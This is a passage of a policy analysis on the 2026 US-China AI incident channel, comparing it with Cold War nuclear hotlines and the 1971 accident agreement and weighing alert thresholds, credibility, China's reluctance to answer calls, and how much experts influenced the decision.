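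The same day, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought and promising to discuss nuclear risks, though Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI. This was another missed opportunity, because repeating the 2024 sentence would have renewed a promise made under Biden and extended it to Russia.

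Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs may take up much of their time, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Chips are another source of friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. A broader AI agreement at the G20 looks unlikely, since Washington has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

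### A comparison with the Cold War

Lonergan thinks it more useful to judge the September measures as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She looks to American and Soviet experience for guidance, but cautions that today's politics and technology are different.

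During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a teleprinter hotline the following year. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Moscow might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war.

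A hotline needs rules for when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set such rules in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which is a closer model for an AI incident channel than the hotline alone.

| | American-Soviet agreement, 1971 | American-Chinese AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message | A possible nuclear detonation that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems; signs of interference with those systems | "Incidents", with no public definition |
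| Who sends it | The country responsible for the weapon, or the one that detects the object or interference | In Bessent's description, the country whose AI model is involved |
| How it travels | Mainly over the 1963 hotline | No public details |
| What happens next | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless or destroy it | No public procedure |
| Legal force | A binding agreement | Separate statements by each government |

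The 1971 agreement already covers interference with warning systems, a danger that analysts now associate with AI, and requires the victim to report it. This is valuable because a government may not know that its own software has strayed into a rival's network, but the rival can ask about the software if it finds it. If the new channel carries only warnings from the country whose model went wrong, it will carry nothing in those cases. The two governments could fix this by letting either side send questions as well as warnings.

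The most obvious gap is in definitions. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A criminal who used an American chatbot to break into a Chinese bank might qualify, and so might a Chinese naval drone that rammed an American ship. The break-in would mainly be a matter for police and regulators, while the ramming could start a fight within minutes.

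The threshold for sending an alert also involves a trade-off. Suppose American AI systems cause 500 incidents a year that affect China, and only one of them could lead to a military clash. If Washington reported all 500, Chinese staff would receive about ten alerts a week and might give the important one little attention. If Washington waited until it was sure an incident was dangerous, the alert could come too late.

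A threshold based on the system affected, as in 1971, would avoid some of these problems. The two countries could agree to report any unexplained contact with a nuclear command or warning network, whatever software caused it. Such events should be rare, and staff would not have to decide whether the software counted as AI, let alone superintelligence.

Staffing matters because a warning has to reach someone who can act on it. Pentagon officers staffed the American end of the 1963 hotline around the clock. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that there had been no public statement on who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. If the Treasury received a warning about a military drone, it would have to pass it to the Pentagon, and its Chinese counterpart would face a similar delay. Private companies could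 add another step. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons, but a government may learn of a fault in a company's AI model only when the company reports it.

The lack of verification is less of a flaw, because nobody verified hotline messages either. But the government receiving a message has to decide whether to believe it, and its decision depends on what it expects from the sender.

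Suppose, as an invented example, that Chinese leaders discover American software in a nuclear command network and consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect that Washington would call it an accident 95% of the time if it was one, and would lie and say the same 60% of the time if it was an attack. A message from Washington calling it an accident would then raise their estimate that it was one from 50% to only 61%. If they put the chance of a lie after an attack at 10%, the same message would raise their estimate to about 90%.

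The two governments could build that kind of credibility by reporting minor incidents honestly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis arrives, in *Before the first AI crisis*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. If the two countries used a channel only in emergencies, neither would have much experience of whether the other told the truth.

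### The unanswered calls of 2023

The main objection to a hotline is that China may not answer. In February 2023 American aircraft shot down what the US government said was a Chinese spy balloon, after it had crossed the United States. Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Baptista and Chen report that Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, cites this episode to question the value of the existing military hotline.

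Freeman thinks the problem lies in the Chinese system, which gives junior officers little power to act on their own when dealing with Americans. Nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A faster or more specialised telephone line would not solve this. Such a delay would be particularly serious with AI, because the dangers Jiang describes could develop in minutes.

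China has also suspended talks to show displeasure. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. This past behaviour suggests that China might be least willing to use an AI channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when it would matter most.

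Written alerts are a partial answer. The balloon calls asked Chinese officials for a conversation, which obliged them to respond, but a written alert can be sent without requiring a reply. If an American system malfunctioned, Washington could send Beijing the facts even if nobody there was ready to talk, and Chinese leaders could consider them in private. This does not help when the malfunction is Chinese, because Beijing would still have to approve a message before sending it.

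Chinese leaders could get round that difficulty by approving in advance a standard one-sentence message for a duty officer to send, saying that a Chinese system had behaved unexpectedly and that an investigation had begun. The fuller report that Qi proposes, with times and affected systems, could follow once leaders had met. This fits a centralised system fairly well, because the officer would be carrying out an instruction from the top rather than making policy. It is uncertain whether the leadership would delegate even this much.

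Advance explanation would help too, because silence can mislead. Suppose Chinese software appears in an American nuclear command network, and American leaders again consider an accident and an attack equally likely. If they expect China to send a message after 95% of accidents and only 10% of attacks, silence lowers their estimate of the chance that it was an accident to about 5%. If they know that Chinese approval is slow, and that only 20% of accidents would bring a message in the first few hours, their estimate falls only to about 47%. A channel that Americans wrongly expect to work quickly could therefore be worse than no channel.

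The AI channel's link to trade talks may give it some protection. China wants those talks to continue, so it may be slower to suspend this channel than one run by the armed forces. But a dispute over tariffs or chips, unrelated to safety, could then disrupt the AI channel.

Jiang's support for a hotline shows that at least one well-connected Chinese scholar considers it workable. But Sisson and Jiang can both recommend one without having to persuade the PLA. The best evidence against Freeman's view would be a prompt Chinese reply during a real dispute, even a small one.

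### How much of this experts caused

Expert warnings preceded every official step but may not have caused any of them. The case for their influence is strongest for the 2024 nuclear statement. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended seeking such a promise, before the Biden administration had adopted the principle itself. Official interest would be hard to explain without specialists, because the public was not demanding such a statement and no accident had prompted it.

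Xi's reasons for agreeing are less certain. Chinese scholars had also warned about AI in nuclear command, so he may have shared their concern. China also gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, which let it appear responsible shortly before Trump returned to office. Both motives could have played a part.

Individual expert proposals had limited influence on the 2026 incident channel. Sisson and Jiang published theirs after the two governments had already planned talks on AI, so it cannot have started the process. The leaders also took up only the least demanding idea, agreeing to a channel that is not clearly a military one. They did not adopt the red lines around nuclear systems or a shared definition of human control. CNAS had recommended confidence-building measures for military AI in 2021, five years before Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel. They might have acted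 sooner if the quality of the advice had been decisive.

Several other motives explain the timing better. Prominent figures in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI regulation, and a channel with China gave Trump something to show them without regulating American companies. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

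Bessent's concerns about AI are only partly about military crises. He has warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, and argues that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. An alert system for model failures and hacking would help defend against such attacks even if it did nothing to prevent a nuclear war.

China also had reasons to talk that were unrelated to escalation. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing values the talks partly for the technology's development. The talks also give China standing as one of two leading AI powers and a place to complain about chip controls. Both leaders wanted to show that relations were improving. The consultant George Chen told Ng that the two countries might start with something easy, such as farm purchases, to show results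 and build trust, since AI and chip controls are more contentious. A channel with no published obligations is one of the few AI measures that could also be easy to agree on.

Experts have probably influenced what officials say more than when they act. Bessent's fear of a "misunderstanding between our two systems" resembles what analysts in both countries have written since 2017. According to Baptista and Chen, Shen Jian told the UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. The summary that Fudan University published does not include this point. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have helped spread this language. Baptista and Chen write that its work helps inform official discussions, but they do not identify an official who changed a decision because of it.

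Expert proposals for an AI channel would probably not have been carried out if trade relations had been worse in 2026. Trump and Xi might also have created a channel for hacking and faulty commercial models even if no expert had warned about military AI. The details they have yet to settle should therefore show more about the experts' influence than the announcements have. Including military officers and requiring alerts about nuclear command systems would suggest that the warnings about crises had influenced the two governments, while a channel that dealt only with commercial models would suggest that they had other concerns.
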